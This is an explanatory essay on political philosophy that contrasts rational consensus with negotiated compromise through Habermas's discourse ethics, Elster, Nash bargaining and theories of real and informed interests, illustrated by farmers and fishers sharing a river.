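# Rational Consensus and Negotiated Compromise: When Interests Converge and When Agents Can Only Bargain

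## Two ways of ending a disagreement

People who disagree about what to do together can settle the matter by argument or negotiation. Argument ends in a rational consensus when the reasons convince everyone that one course of action serves an interest they share. Negotiation ends in a compromise when the parties keep their opposed aims and each accepts less than it wanted because failing to agree would be worse.

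Suppose farmers upstream and fishers downstream share a river. The farmers dip their sheep against parasites and empty the old dip into the water. The fishers coat their hulls with a paint that leaches copper. Every household in the valley drinks from wells that draw on the river, so nobody gains from poisoning it, and argument may well settle the matter once a chemist has shown what the dip and the paint do. The two groups also disagree about who gets the water in August, when the farmers want it on their fields and the fishers want it in the channel, deep enough for the fish to move. Each side can accept every fact in the other's case and still want the water. This looks like a dispute over how to divide something, which people usually settle by haggling.

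The distinction in this form comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (June 1929 – March 2026). In *Legitimation Crisis* (German 1973, English 1975), he asked how a state that intervenes in the economy can justify itself to the people who live with the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, the best case is justification by argument, from norms that express interests everyone can share; failing that, various kinds of compromise remain. The American mathematician John Nash had already treated bargaining as a two-person game in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) and derived a solution from a few general assumptions. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster brought the two literatures together. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) contrasted politics as public debate with politics as a compromise between fixed private interests. In *L'usage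 stratégique de l'argumentation*, the French version of a 1995 essay, Elster (2005) contrasted arguing and bargaining as two ways of talking, using the constitution-makers of Philadelphia and Paris as his main examples.

### What people disagree about

A person's preference is what she would choose among her options as she now sees them. Her interest is what would be good for her, or what she would want on reflection. A value is a standard she uses to judge options for other people as well as for herself, for instance that rivers should run wild. A belief is what she takes to be true.

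Elster uses "interest" to mean the pursuit of material advantage, while Habermas reserves the word for needs that have become detached from shared tradition as people become conscious of a conflict. The wider sense suits the river case better because it allows that a farmer can be wrong about her own interest. Preferences can also be poor evidence of interests because people may persuade themselves that they don't want what they can't have. Elster illustrates this with the fable of the fox who calls the grapes sour because he can't have them. Similarly, a fisher who says, thirty years after the last salmon, that he never much cared for salmon may still have lost something.

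Suppose the farmers oppose a ban on the dip because they believe it breaks down within a mile, and the fishers believe it does not. Both want clean wells and disagree only about a fact, which they can settle by taking samples. Splitting the difference would make no sense. If one side puts the safe limit at two parts per million and the other at ten, a limit of six would be right only by chance. Elster makes the same point about wage talks, where the two sides often argue over expected inflation or the firm's finances. He says they can no more bargain over such things than over tomorrow's weather.

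The farmers may also know exactly what the dip does and still misjudge what they have at stake. They count the price of the cheap dip and forget that their own children drink from the wells. They need a conversation in which people question what they want as well as how to get it, because more chemistry will not help. In Habermas's account of argument, participants may examine one another's interpretations of their needs, on condition that each can still recognise what he himself wants in the result. Without that condition, anyone who claimed to know the farmers' interest better than they do could overrule them.

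Conflicts of values are harder to resolve. Some of the fishers believe the river should have no weirs, whatever the catch, and would believe it even if they never fished again. No measurement bears on that belief, and it is not obvious that money could compensate them for a weir. Philosophers have long disputed whether argument can help resolve such conflicts. Habermas grants that people hold different ultimate values, but he thinks argument can help separate the interests they could share from those that remain particular. In practice, the remedy is to give reasons for as long as they persuade anyone, then look for an arrangement that lets both sides live by their values, such as leaving one tributary without a weir.

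In August there will be too little water for both the field and the channel, even if everyone agrees on the flow figures, sees their own interests clearly and thinks that both livelihoods deserve respect. The remedy for a scarce good is to divide it or find more of it. Argument can help the parties decide what division would be fair, but it cannot remove the shortage.

A quarrel usually has several of these sources, and the parties may not know how much each contributes. For example, a bitter row over water shares can turn out to come from a faulty gauge at the bridge.

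### Consensus, compromise, bargaining, voting

A rationally motivated consensus is an agreement that the parties reach because the reasons convince them, not because of threats, rewards or deception. A unanimous agreement does not meet this definition if, for example, every household in a valley signs a petition only because the mill owner holds its debts.

A compromise is a settlement in which each party accepts less than it wants because it prefers that to no settlement. Parties usually reach one by bargaining, which Elster describes as an exchange of threats and promises. But bargaining can break down, and people can reach a compromise without bargaining, for example by tossing a coin or asking a neighbour to propose a split.

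Voting turns people's stated preferences into a decision through a rule, such as majority rule. Nobody has to convince anyone or offer anyone anything. Elster takes social choice theory, the formal study of such rules, as the clearest statement of the view that the secret vote is the decisive political act and that people's preferences are given. If the valley has forty farming households and twenty-five fishing households, a majority can send all the river's water to the fields. A ballot on which people only rank the options doesn't record that the fishers would lose their living while the farmers would gain a second cut of hay. Voters may also do better by misreporting their preferences, and Elster points out that the winning option may then be one that everyone likes less than another. A vote does end the dispute, in the sense that everyone knows what will happen next.

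### Three kinds of game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can sort situations by how much the parties' interests coincide. In the tables below, each cell gives the farmers' payoff first and the fishers' second. Higher numbers are better.

In a common-interest game the payoffs of the players rise and fall together. The poison is such a case if cleaning up costs nothing worth counting:

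| | Fishers change their paint | Fishers keep their paint |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmers treat the dip** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Farmers dump the dip** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither group has any reason to mislead the other, and only ignorance can spoil the outcome. But this depends heavily on the assumption about costs. Suppose that cleaning up costs each group 2.5. If both clean up, each now gets 0.5, which is still better than the 0 each gets if neither does. Yet each group does better by polluting, whatever the other does: it gets 1 instead of 0.5 if the other cleans up, and 0 instead of −1.5 if the other does not. Both groups can have excellent reasons to agree that the river should be clean, but it will stay dirty unless something holds them to the agreement. Habermas allows for this when he says that norms may still need to be backed by compulsion, since nobody knows how far people would follow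 justified norms voluntarily.

Adding the cost makes this a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. In another example, the valley could build a reservoir to store the winter rain, but only if both groups pay for it and agree on when to release the water. They have to bargain over the timing because a spring release suits the crops and an autumn release suits the fish.

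| | Fishers back spring release | Fishers back autumn release |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmers back spring release** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Farmers back autumn release** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Each group would rather have the other's timetable than no reservoir. This fits Nash's opening definition, in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. The economist Alvin Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, defines a bargaining problem as a set *S* of payoff pairs that the players can reach by agreeing, and a disagreement point *s*, the pair they get if they do not agree. Here *s* is (0, 0). *S* contains (3, 1) and (1, 3), and also (2, 2) if the groups are willing to toss a coin between the timetables, since each then expects the average of 3 and 1. Both groups do better under any of these than at the disagreement point. Nash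 set out to determine which one they should settle on.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Suppose that a warden divides a fixed August flow evenly, except that a group which petitions for more gets two extra units if the other group stays at home. Measured against the even split, the payoffs are:

| | Fishers petition | Fishers stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmers petition** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |
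| **Farmers stay at home** | −2, 2 | 0, 0 |

No cell is better for both groups than any other, so strictly speaking they have nothing to bargain about, and Roth considers only problems in which both sides could benefit. Real disputes over water shares do lead to bargaining because there is often no warden, and failure to agree means broken sluices and lawyers' fees. Between any two ways of sharing the flow, one group's gain is still the other's loss, but a range of divisions would leave both groups better off than a fight. The table also assumes that a unit of water is worth the same to both groups at all times. If the fish run for only ten days and the crops can wait that long, both groups can gain from a timetable, and the game is no longer zero-sum.

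### Reaching understanding and getting one's way

All three tables take the payoffs as fixed. A player looks for her best move and has no reason to ask whether she should want what she wants. Habermas's distinction between two kinds of social action starts from this limitation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people engaged in communicative action coordinate by reaching an understanding about claims that each of them is free to reject. A speaker implicitly guarantees that she could give good reasons for what she says. When a fisher tells a farmer, "You shouldn't be pumping with the river this low," the farmer can challenge the remark's truth by disputing that the river is low, its rightness by disputing that low water creates any such duty, or its sincerity by disputing that the fisher means it. In strategic action, people try to influence one another to achieve their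 own ends. If the fisher says, "Pump again and we'll block the road to the market," the farmer will first wonder whether they would really do it. Elster distinguishes arguing, in which people claim that what they say is valid, from bargaining, in which they claim that it is credible.

Conflict can push people from one kind of action into the other. Habermas would say that as long as everyone accepts an old custom that fields come first until midsummer, they act on shared values and hardly think of their interests as opposed. Once the fishers see the custom as unjust, they start to behave like competitors for a scarce good.

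Habermas tended to describe strategic actors as egocentric, but his critics have the stronger argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several who object that strategic action can be unselfish and can sustain stable cooperation. A delegate who bargains ruthlessly for the fishers' widows' fund acts strategically but wants nothing for himself. Most commentators also think Habermas failed to prove his more ambitious claim that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones and not the other way round. The distinction between communicative and strategic action depends only on whether a speaker is trying to convince the other person with reasons or move him by some other means, so it doesn't require either idea.

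People who disagree can go wrong by bargaining over an interest they share, or by claiming a common interest when theirs conflict. The valley council would make the first mistake if it let the farmers dump dip in alternate weeks in return for a deeper channel in August. It would be trading away clean wells, even though argument would have shown that everyone wants them. Habermas calls such a deal a pseudo-compromise, and he uses the same name for a deal between parties with unequal power. The council would make the second mistake if it declared full irrigation to be "the interest of the valley", because it would be describing the fishers' loss as a common good. *Pluralist* theorists of democracy worry about this second mistake because, according to *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation*, some conflicts of interest cannot be folded into a larger common good without distortion.

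People can avoid both mistakes only if they know which interests they share, and they can be wrong about that. Habermas holds that only argument can test whether an interest is shared. If he is right, the farmers and the fishers have to argue about the August water before they can know whether they must bargain over it.

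## How argument can show that an interest is shared

Suppose the farmers and fishers argue about the river and agree because it is late and they want to go home. Their agreement would not show that they have a common interest. Habermas calls the kind of argument that could show this "practical discourse". In practical discourse, people argue about whether a norm is right, and only the better argument is supposed to count. A norm is a general rule about what people may expect of one another, such as "nobody pumps after dark".

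### Why norms call for reasons

In *Legitimation Crisis*, Habermas begins with a rival view from the German philosopher K. H. Ilting, who holds that norms arise from demands. The farmers want the fishers to keep their nets off the weir, the fishers want the farmers to stop pumping at noon, and each side gives in to the other's demand because it has some motive to. In Ilting's view, once they have struck this bargain, it makes no sense to ask whether the resulting norm is justified.

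Habermas replies that this cannot explain why a norm binds anyone. If the farmers agreed to stop pumping at noon only because they feared the fishers, that fear gives them no reason to keep stopping once the fishers have grown old and harmless. Ilting answers that people also accept a basic norm of keeping their agreements, but then one can ask what motive they have for accepting that norm. If every change of motive releases a party from a norm, the norm is no different from an order that someone obeys while it suits him. If only some changes do, people need a way to tell good grounds for revising a norm from bad ones, which requires asking for reasons. Habermas concludes that to call a norm valid is to claim that reasons could bring everyone affected to accept it.

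This argument shows that people treat norms as more than standing orders, but they could be mistaken. Ilting could say that people keep most bargains because they fear for their reputations, and that they confuse this fear with an obligation.

So Habermas also has to show that reasons can settle such questions. He thinks Max Weber and Karl Popper gave argument too small a role because they recognised only deductive proof. A deduction's conclusion is already contained in its premises, so a critic could check whether a person's values are consistent and her goals feasible, but could do no more. Habermas turns instead to the philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and Stephen Toulmin, who studied arguments that give good grounds for a conclusion without proving it. "The wells went bad the week you emptied the dip" is an argument of this kind. "Your rule would leave twenty-five households without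 a living" is another, and it bears on what people should do.

### The test

Put as a procedure, the test in *Legitimation Crisis* has five steps:

1. Someone proposes a norm and someone else disputes it. The participants stop taking the norm for granted and treat it as a hypothesis, which they compare with alternatives.
2. Everyone whom the norm would affect may take part, raise any subject and say anything that helps to test the norm.
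3. Nobody uses any force except that of the better argument, and nobody pursues any aim except finding the right answer.
4. The participants examine how each of them interprets his needs, as well as what the norm would do.
5. If everyone comes to accept the norm under these conditions, it expresses an interest they have in common.

Habermas argues that if people who are free to refuse agree on an interest, they share it, because they will accept only what all of them can want. They have also agreed without deception, because they questioned their needs as well as their facts. He calls such interests generalisable and defines them as "needs that can be communicatively shared".

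For an interest to be shared, the definition seems to require that someone can state a need as a reason for a general rule, and that everyone else, having heard it, can accept it as a reason too. Having the same need is not enough, since two people with one cup of water between them quarrel because both are thirsty. People can also share an interest without having the same need. A man who draws his water from a spring on the hill can accept that his neighbours must drink, and support a rule that protects their wells.

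Habermas calls a conversation that fully meets these conditions an *ideal speech situation*. No village meeting has ever met them fully, but he thinks that people who argue in earnest have to assume that theirs comes close enough. If the farmers announced, "We locked the fishers out and then satisfied ourselves that the rule is fair to them," they would undermine their own claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas used such contradictions to identify the rules of argument but did not think they could justify those rules. *Communicative Ethics* (Habermas 1998) also includes among the assumptions people make when they argue that everyone has an equal opportunity to contribute and that everyone means what they say.

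### The two principles, and what changed after 1973

In 1973 Habermas thought that an ethics of this kind needed no principles because the rules of speech would be enough. Ten years later, in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action*, he stated two principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces how he reworded them.

Under the 1983 form of the discourse principle, (D), a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone affected approves of it, or could approve of it, as a participant in a practical discourse. Under the principle of universalisation, (U), the participants argue about whether everyone affected can accept the consequences and side effects that general observance of the norm would probably have for the satisfaction of each person's interests, and whether everyone prefers them to those of the known alternatives. Habermas compared (U) to the principle of induction,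 because people arguing about a norm need a principle to get from their separate interests to a common rule, just as scientists need one to get from single observations to a law.

Immanuel Kant proposed that a person test a maxim by asking whether he could will it as a universal law. A farmer could do that alone, but he would have to imagine the fishers' lives for himself, and he would probably imagine them as a farmer would live them. Habermas thinks Kant could overlook this danger because he assumed that people's circumstances and interests were much alike. When they differ, each person has to test the norm from her own understanding of herself and hear how others test it from theirs.

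In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas widened (D) to cover every norm of action, legal as well as moral, and kept (U) for morality. He also began with (D), whereas in 1983 he had tried to derive (U) from the rules of argument and then (D) from (U). A few years later he settled on a wording of (U) in which a norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could jointly and freely accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for each person's interests and value-orientations. This wording drops the comparison with known alternatives, which makes (U) easier to satisfy, because two groups that could accept either of two rules no longer have to prefer the same one.

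The book also separates three kinds of question that Habermas had not earlier distinguished. Pragmatic questions concern the means to a given end, such as how to store winter rain cheaply. Ethical questions concern what is good for a person or community given their history and character, such as whether the valley's residents still want it to be a fishing valley. Moral questions concern what is equally in everyone's interest. Whether anyone may leave the households downstream without drinking water is a moral question, and Habermas holds that the answer overrides whatever the residents decide about the valley's character. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article on Habermas adds that norms are not assigned to these categories in advance, so people can examine the same rule about weirs in all three ways.

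Habermas also changed his view of bargaining. In 1973 he treated compromise as a form of power that could be justified only indirectly. By 1992 he treated it as an ordinary part of lawmaking, which legislators may use when the interests in dispute prove to be particular, provided that the terms of the bargaining are fair. His principle of democracy holds that statutes are legitimate only if all citizens could assent to them in a legally organised process of discussion, and this process allows fair compromises as well as pragmatic, ethical and moral reasons.

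### Agreeing for the same reasons

*Between Facts and Norms* distinguishes consensus from compromise by the reasons people have for accepting the result. The parties to a compromise may each have different reasons, but a rationally motivated consensus exists only where the same reasons convince everyone in the same way. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas draws a similar contrast between agreement and contract. People who agree accept reasons for thinking the norm is right, while people who make a contract each find it advantageous from their own position.

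The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes neighbours on a rural road who talk things over and find that they all want the snow cleared, and that taking turns is the best way to do it. A rich recluse on the same road would rather pressure the mayor than talk to anyone. He might still join the rota because he is selling his house and wants the road to look tidy for buyers. The agreement would then be unanimous, but his assent would give the neighbours no evidence about whether the rota is fair, and he would stop clearing snow once the house was sold. Habermas needs the requirement that everyone agree for the same reasons, because without it an agreement would be poor evidence of a shared interest and no more binding than Ilting's contract.

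People can share an interest even if they do not all gain the same thing from it. A farmer may care about wells because her children drink from them. A childless fisher cannot have that reason, but he can accept the fact that children drink from the wells as a reason for a rule. Habermas holds that reasons no longer depend on who offers them once participants give everyone's interests equal consideration. Such equal consideration is demanding, and some theorists accept agreements that people support for different reasons.

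### A rule that passes and a rule that fails

One possible rule is that nobody may put anything into the river that makes the well water unsafe. A hill farmer disputes it because he has no other way to get rid of his sheep dip. The valley's residents call a meeting that includes households that neither farm nor fish, and someone speaks for the children. A chemist reports what the dip and the paint do. Then the participants question one another's needs. The farmers first said they needed the river to carry off the dip, but under questioning they agree that what they need is healthy sheep and a safe place to empty the troughs.

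Next, the people at the meeting ask what would happen if everyone kept the rule. The large farms could dig disposal pits, but the hill farmer has only rock under his soil and would lose his flock. He cannot accept that, so the original rule fails. Someone adds that the valley will pay for a common pit. Now the hill farmer keeps his sheep, the fishers pay a little more for their paint, and everyone can drink. They all accept the amended rule for the same reason, that people have to drink from the river and nobody has to lose his living to make that possible. The amended rule, which they reached through argument, expresses a generalisable interest.

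The rule "in August the fields have first call on the water" fares worse. The fishers dispute it in a discussion where everyone has a say. Nobody doubts that in a dry year the rule gives the farmers a second cut of hay and leaves the channel too low for the fish to run. When the participants turn to needs, the farmers ask whether the fishers need this catch or simply an income, and the fishers ask whether anybody needs a second cut of hay. Suppose that after long discussion each side still thinks its account of its own needs is accurate. The fishers would then have to accept losing their living under the rule, and the farmers can give no reason that persuades them to. Threats might make them accept it, but would end the discourse. The opposite rule, "the channel comes first", fails in the same way in any year when following it would kill the crops.

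So the interest in August water looks particular on both sides, though the failure of two rules does not prove that every rule would fail. Both groups might still accept a rule that gives water first to whatever would die without it. A shared interest can also look particular because one obstinate person rejects every argument. The test can provide evidence of a shared interest by producing a norm that everyone accepts, but it cannot prove that no shared interest exists. The farmers and fishers will have to judge for themselves when to stop arguing and start bargaining.

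### Whether the test presupposes a morality

The rules of discourse sound like moral rules, since they require people to include everyone, treat them as equals, tell the truth and not bully anyone. If they are moral rules, deriving a morality of equal respect from them is circular. Habermas knew of this difficulty in 1973. The German philosopher Paul Lorenzen had admitted that accepting a moral principle takes an "act of faith", though he thought that practice in deliberation could train people to be reasonable. Habermas answered that no act of faith is needed, because people who talk to one another as responsible agents already expect that they could justify their norms if asked.

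In his later, more careful answer, Habermas writes that the rules govern only the exchange of arguments. Someone who must let an opponent speak in a debate does not owe him anything once the debate is over. The rules help people find out which statements are justified, much as a rule against hiding data does in a laboratory. They become relevant to morality only when people apply them to a proposed norm.

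This removes the circularity but leaves a gap in the argument. Habermas claims that where everyone may speak on equal terms, without deception or coercion, only reasons that give equal weight to everybody's interests can affect the result. This does not follow, because the fishers might hear all sides and become sincerely convinced that the families who settled the valley first deserve more of the water. In *Ethik und Dialog* (1986), the German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer made the related objection that duties of rationality concern arguments, no matter who makes them, while moral duties concern people, no matter how bad their arguments are.

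According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither Habermas's critics nor his followers, with the possible exception of William Rehg, believe that (U) follows from his premises. He came to present (U) as a hypothesis, supported in part by a theory of how modern societies develop. Amy Allen objects that this theory treats European modernity as the more advanced form of life. Seyla Benhabib had suggested openly adding universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity as moral premises, and that seems the better course. People who already accept that everyone's interests count can use the test without waiting for a proof, but the test gives others little reason to start accepting it.

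### Needs and the values behind them

Thomas McCarthy, the American philosopher who translated *Legitimation Crisis*, raised a different problem in *Ideals and Illusions* (1991). People understand their needs through the values of a particular culture. If they do not share those values, they may be unable to agree on what interests are at stake, let alone on whether those interests are general. A farmer may see the salmon run as a source of income that money could replace, while a family that has fished the river for six generations may see it as their reason for living there. They cannot agree on how large the loss would be before asking whether a rule that causes it is acceptable, because the size of the loss depends on whose description they use.

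The later wording of (U) partly addresses this, since it requires a norm to be acceptable in light of each person's value-orientations as well as her interests. Habermas also says that participants must be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others, including the language they use to do so. He can refer questions about a community's way of life to ethical discourse, where he expects answers to hold only for that community.

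Habermas's reply works where different descriptions support the same rule. The family and the farmer can both want clean wells whatever they think of salmon. It fails where the choice of rule depends on the description, because then people will also disagree about whether they face a moral question or an ethical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Benhabib, Hilary Putnam and McCarthy among those who deny that Habermas can separate moral questions from ethical ones, and names Rainer Forst as one of the few who defend him. Habermas conceded that a remnant of the good survives at the core of the right. McCarthy has the stronger argument, because a willingness to revise one's self-description may bring people closer together, but the procedure does not guarantee that it will.

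### How much can pass

Even among people with similar values, few specific rules will win everyone's agreement. Habermas's example of norms that would pass is norms that express human rights. The moral domain also shrank as his theory developed, from all norms and values that guide action to a small set of strict universal norms.

Habermas accepts this and argues that morality covers fewer questions than critics suppose. Deciding what a valid norm requires in a particular case is a separate task, for which he adopts the legal theorist Klaus Günther's principle of appropriateness. Most of what a council or parliament decides is pragmatic, ethical or a matter for bargaining. But his principle of democracy also demands unanimity, which is harder to defend there. Bohman (1994), in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State*, argues that the agreement of all citizens is too high a standard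 for legitimate law and would replace it with the agreement of majorities that have deliberated.

Habermas's reply succeeds as a defence of a moral theory, but it also means that argument of this kind will settle rather few disputes. Its main use may be to expose invalid norms, which is how the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reads (D). People in the valley can use (D) to reject "the fields come first", but they will need another way to choose the dates on which the sluices open.

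### Whether agreement proves anything

Wellmer also attacked the link between consensus and validity. He argued that if good reasons have already convinced someone that a norm is right, learning that everyone else agrees gives her no further reason to believe it, and that agreement does not make bad reasons any better. He added that she cannot tell from inside a discussion whether it was free of hidden pressure. McCarthy had raised this last difficulty in his introduction to *Legitimation Crisis*, where he asked how anyone could distinguish a true consensus from one that only looks true.

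Habermas holds that participants must stay open to objections nobody has yet made, so an agreement is not valid merely because people reached it. He says that agreement about facts only points to the truth, but that agreement about a norm helps to make it valid, because a norm's validity lies partly in its being worthy of everyone's recognition.

That stronger claim runs into difficulty because "everyone affected" can include people who are not yet born. Others will have to speak for them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when enough parties are absent, a real conversation is hard to distinguish from one person's thought experiment. Christopher McMahon adds that if the group's joint verdict is what counts, each member has to wait for all the others to judge, so nobody can begin. If the members instead judge separately and happen to agree, Habermas's view loses much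 of what distinguishes it from Kant's.

Wellmer is right about actual agreements, and Habermas concedes as much. But the objection is weaker against agreement about interests than against agreement about facts. Ten villagers who agree that the dip is harmless add nothing to the chemist's measurements, but if they agree that a rule leaves each of them able to make a living, they supply evidence that the chemist could not, because each knows something about her own life that the others don't. Their agreement is only as reliable as that knowledge. A fisher who has persuaded himself that he never cared for salmon will agree, sincerely and under no pressure, to a rule under which he loses the river.

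## Seeing one's interests truly and with enough information

Suppose everyone in the valley votes to drain the marsh. The farmers want more pasture, though their sheep need shelter instead. The fishers would once have fought for the marsh because young salmon feed there, but they gave up on the salmon years ago and now believe they never cared about them. Nobody knows that the marsh cleans the water that reaches the lower wells. Nobody has lied or made threats, yet the whole valley would be worse off without the marsh. Their agreement is poor evidence of a shared interest, because each group might change its mind if it saw its own situation more clearly.

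Two of Habermas's requirements bear on such cases. People must agree "without deception", which is why his test has them question their own needs. They must also have "adequate knowledge of the limiting conditions and functional imperatives of their society". A limiting condition is something people cannot change for now, such as how much rain falls. A functional imperative is something that must get done for the society to carry on, such as bringing in a harvest.

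The people of the valley need both an argument about needs and a survey of the marsh. The argument might lead the farmers to talk about shelter and remind the fishers of what they used to want, but no one would learn about the danger to the wells unless someone had tested the water. A survey would reveal that danger but might leave the fishers as indifferent to salmon as before.

### Interests that nobody raises

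People often never hold the discourse that would show which interests they share. Habermas therefore wants a way to tell whether existing rules override an interest that people would turn out to share. He calls such overriding the suppression of generalisable interests.

Suppose the miller's family has always held the keys to the sluices, and people in the valley say that the river belongs to the mill. A sluice-keeper who answered to everyone would suit the farmers and the fishers better, but nobody proposes one. The saying would be an ideology in Habermas's sense, because it makes the family's control look rightful and discourages people from asking whether it is.

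To show that a custom suppresses a shared interest, a critic has to compare the custom with the rules people would have accepted if they had argued the matter out with adequate knowledge. Since they never did, he has to identify their interests in some other way. Habermas considers several methods that the German sociologist Claus Offe had surveyed. The critic cannot rely on a list of fixed human needs, because no theory of human drives has made such a list plausible and testable. Nor can he deduce people's interests from where he thinks history is moving, because he would be assuming what he set out to show.

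Habermas proposes that the critic act as an advocate and simulate the missing discourse. The critic picks out groups whose interests conflict, or would conflict if people noticed them, and works out which interests they could all accept as common. To find what each group has at stake, he imagines them in open conflict, forced to recognise their interests and fight for them. He can also look for outward signs, such as a gap between law and practice, or demands that people press in a neighbouring country but nobody raises at home. Comparing two countries, however, misses demands that go unheard in both.

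Habermas stresses that a simulated discourse yields only a hypothesis. To confirm it directly, the groups themselves would have to hold the discourse. A critic can confirm it indirectly if the interests he ascribes to people help him predict what they will fight over. For example, if he is right about the sluices, people in the valley should quarrel over the keys when the old miller dies.

That kind of confirmation is rather weak because it relies on Habermas's assumption that the interests people defend in a conflict are close enough to those they would bring to a reasoned argument. People in a fight often demand more than they need. A quarrel over the keys would show that people resented the miller's control, but not that they wanted a common sluice-keeper, since the farmers and the fishers might each want the keys for themselves. Only a real discussion between them could settle which they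 wanted.

### Real interests and adapted wants

Gilabert's *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique* describes two tests of a person's "real" interests that the philosopher Raymond Geuss outlined in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). Under the perfect-knowledge test, her real interests are those she would form if she knew all the facts about her situation and what would satisfy her. Under the optimal-conditions test, they are those she would form if she were free, meaning not destitute, not coerced and correctly informed. For a fisher who owes money to the miller, the first test depends on what he would want if he knew everything about the sluices. The second also depends on what he would want if he owed the miller nothing.

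Both tests have difficulties. Some people might know everything and still want monstrous things, though Geuss thinks this objection brings in morality where it does not belong. Nobody lives in optimal conditions, so what people would want there may seem irrelevant to them now. Gilabert replies that people can still see which changes would bring them closer to such conditions. The fisher, for example, can imagine being out of debt without living in a perfect society.

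Geuss leaves it to people to correct their own views of their interests. In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books piece *Ideal Speech*, he describes critical theories as "enabling those agents to determine what their true interests are". He also holds that the agents must be the final judges of whether they are free.

Gilabert accepts this as a way of finding out what people's interests are, but he denies that it explains what makes an interest real. In his view, the fisher would want the marsh if he knew more because it is good for him, rather than the other way round. He thinks some things, such as friendship, knowledge and the use of one's abilities, benefit people whether or not they already want them. His best argument is that people who change their minds about what to want often think they have corrected a mistake. In the valley the two views would usually give the same answer,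 but they would differ if the fisher knew everything, owed nothing and still didn't want the marsh.

Elster's work on adaptive preferences, such as the fox's distaste for grapes he can't reach, addresses a different fault. Gilabert reports Elster's view that people low down in an unequal society may lower their aims to avoid frustration. More facts may not help them. The fisher can know exactly how many salmon the river used to hold and still say, sincerely, that he doesn't care. The fault lies in how he formed his preference, and the standard for correcting it is what he would want if the salmon had always been within reach.

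An outsider may see the pattern when the fisher cannot, but only the fisher can show whether it explains his case. If the salmon came back and he went fishing for them the next morning, that would be good evidence that he had only talked himself out of wanting them. It would not be conclusive, because people also take up pleasures they never missed. Giving up what one cannot have is also often sensible, and Gilabert notes that an attitude with a dubious origin may still be correct. Evidence of adaptation is therefore a reason to ask people again when they have more options, not to assume that they want the opposite of what they say.

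### The fully informed adviser

The American philosopher Peter Railton set a more demanding standard in 1986. In a LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author quote his definition of a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and made no mistakes in his reasoning. The standard is therefore what an imaginary, better-informed version of the person would advise him to want.

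Railton's account uses a fully informed adviser because a fully informed person has different needs from the person she advises. A farmer who does not know whether her well is safe ought to have it tested. If she knew everything, she would already know the result and have no use for the test, but she would still want her uninformed self to get one.

Loeb (1995) traces theories of this kind to two intuitions: that a person's good must have some connection with what moves her, and that what moves her is a better guide when she knows the facts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are too incompatible to be happy together. He also imagines someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but would love it.

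The philosopher David Enoch objects that these two intuitions do not fit together. People put new batteries in a watch because there is a correct time, and the watch may not show it. If whatever the watch showed became the correct time, there would be no reason to improve it. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, Enoch sees no reason to improve those desires first, unless they are supposed to track a good that exists independently of them.

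Sobel answers that people want information so that their desires respond to what an option is really like. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream he likes best will rinse his mouth between flavours so that other tastes, such as toothpaste, don't affect his judgment. He need not think there is a correct favourite apart from his own tastes. This is a good answer to Enoch, since the bride wanted a happy marriage to a man who turned out not to exist. It justifies giving people information about their options but leaves open how much of that information one person could take in.

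### Whether one mind could hold it all

Rosati (1995) calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts and argues that full information would turn the adviser into someone else. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a person who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser must be able to feel for her friends to understand how much this hurts them. If she has no such feeling herself, she may not care what her adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't need to order a chocolate pudding merely because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would enjoy it.

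Rosati also doubts that a single adviser could appreciate every life open to a person. Someone normally has to be sensitive already to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, while only an insensitive person would find a life of cheerful obtuseness attractive. An adviser who could enter fully into both would change so completely between them that no settled person would remain to prefer either. Norlin points out that this shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

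Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had already called the approach unworkable, though he later defended its rationale against Enoch. As crazy88 and the co-author reconstruct the argument, Sobel assumes that people have to live some lives to judge them, and that living one life can spoil their judgement of another. The adviser would then have to live each life in turn, forgetting the last one before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from inside a very different one may be nothing like living it, and the procedure might drive the adviser mad.

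The adviser's standards may also rise too high. Having known every perfection, he might see the actual person's life as a healthy man sees life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. A person's adviser at twenty may also disagree with the same person's adviser at sixty. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

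The simplest reply is to require less information. Norlin suggests limiting the adviser's knowledge to what the person herself can know, and thinks Rosati might accept such a theory. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* likewise distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones and defends only the informed kind. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's worry about authority by counting a person's ideals among her motives. A tactless woman who hopes to become kinder would then have reason to listen to a kinder adviser, though a woman with no such hope would not.

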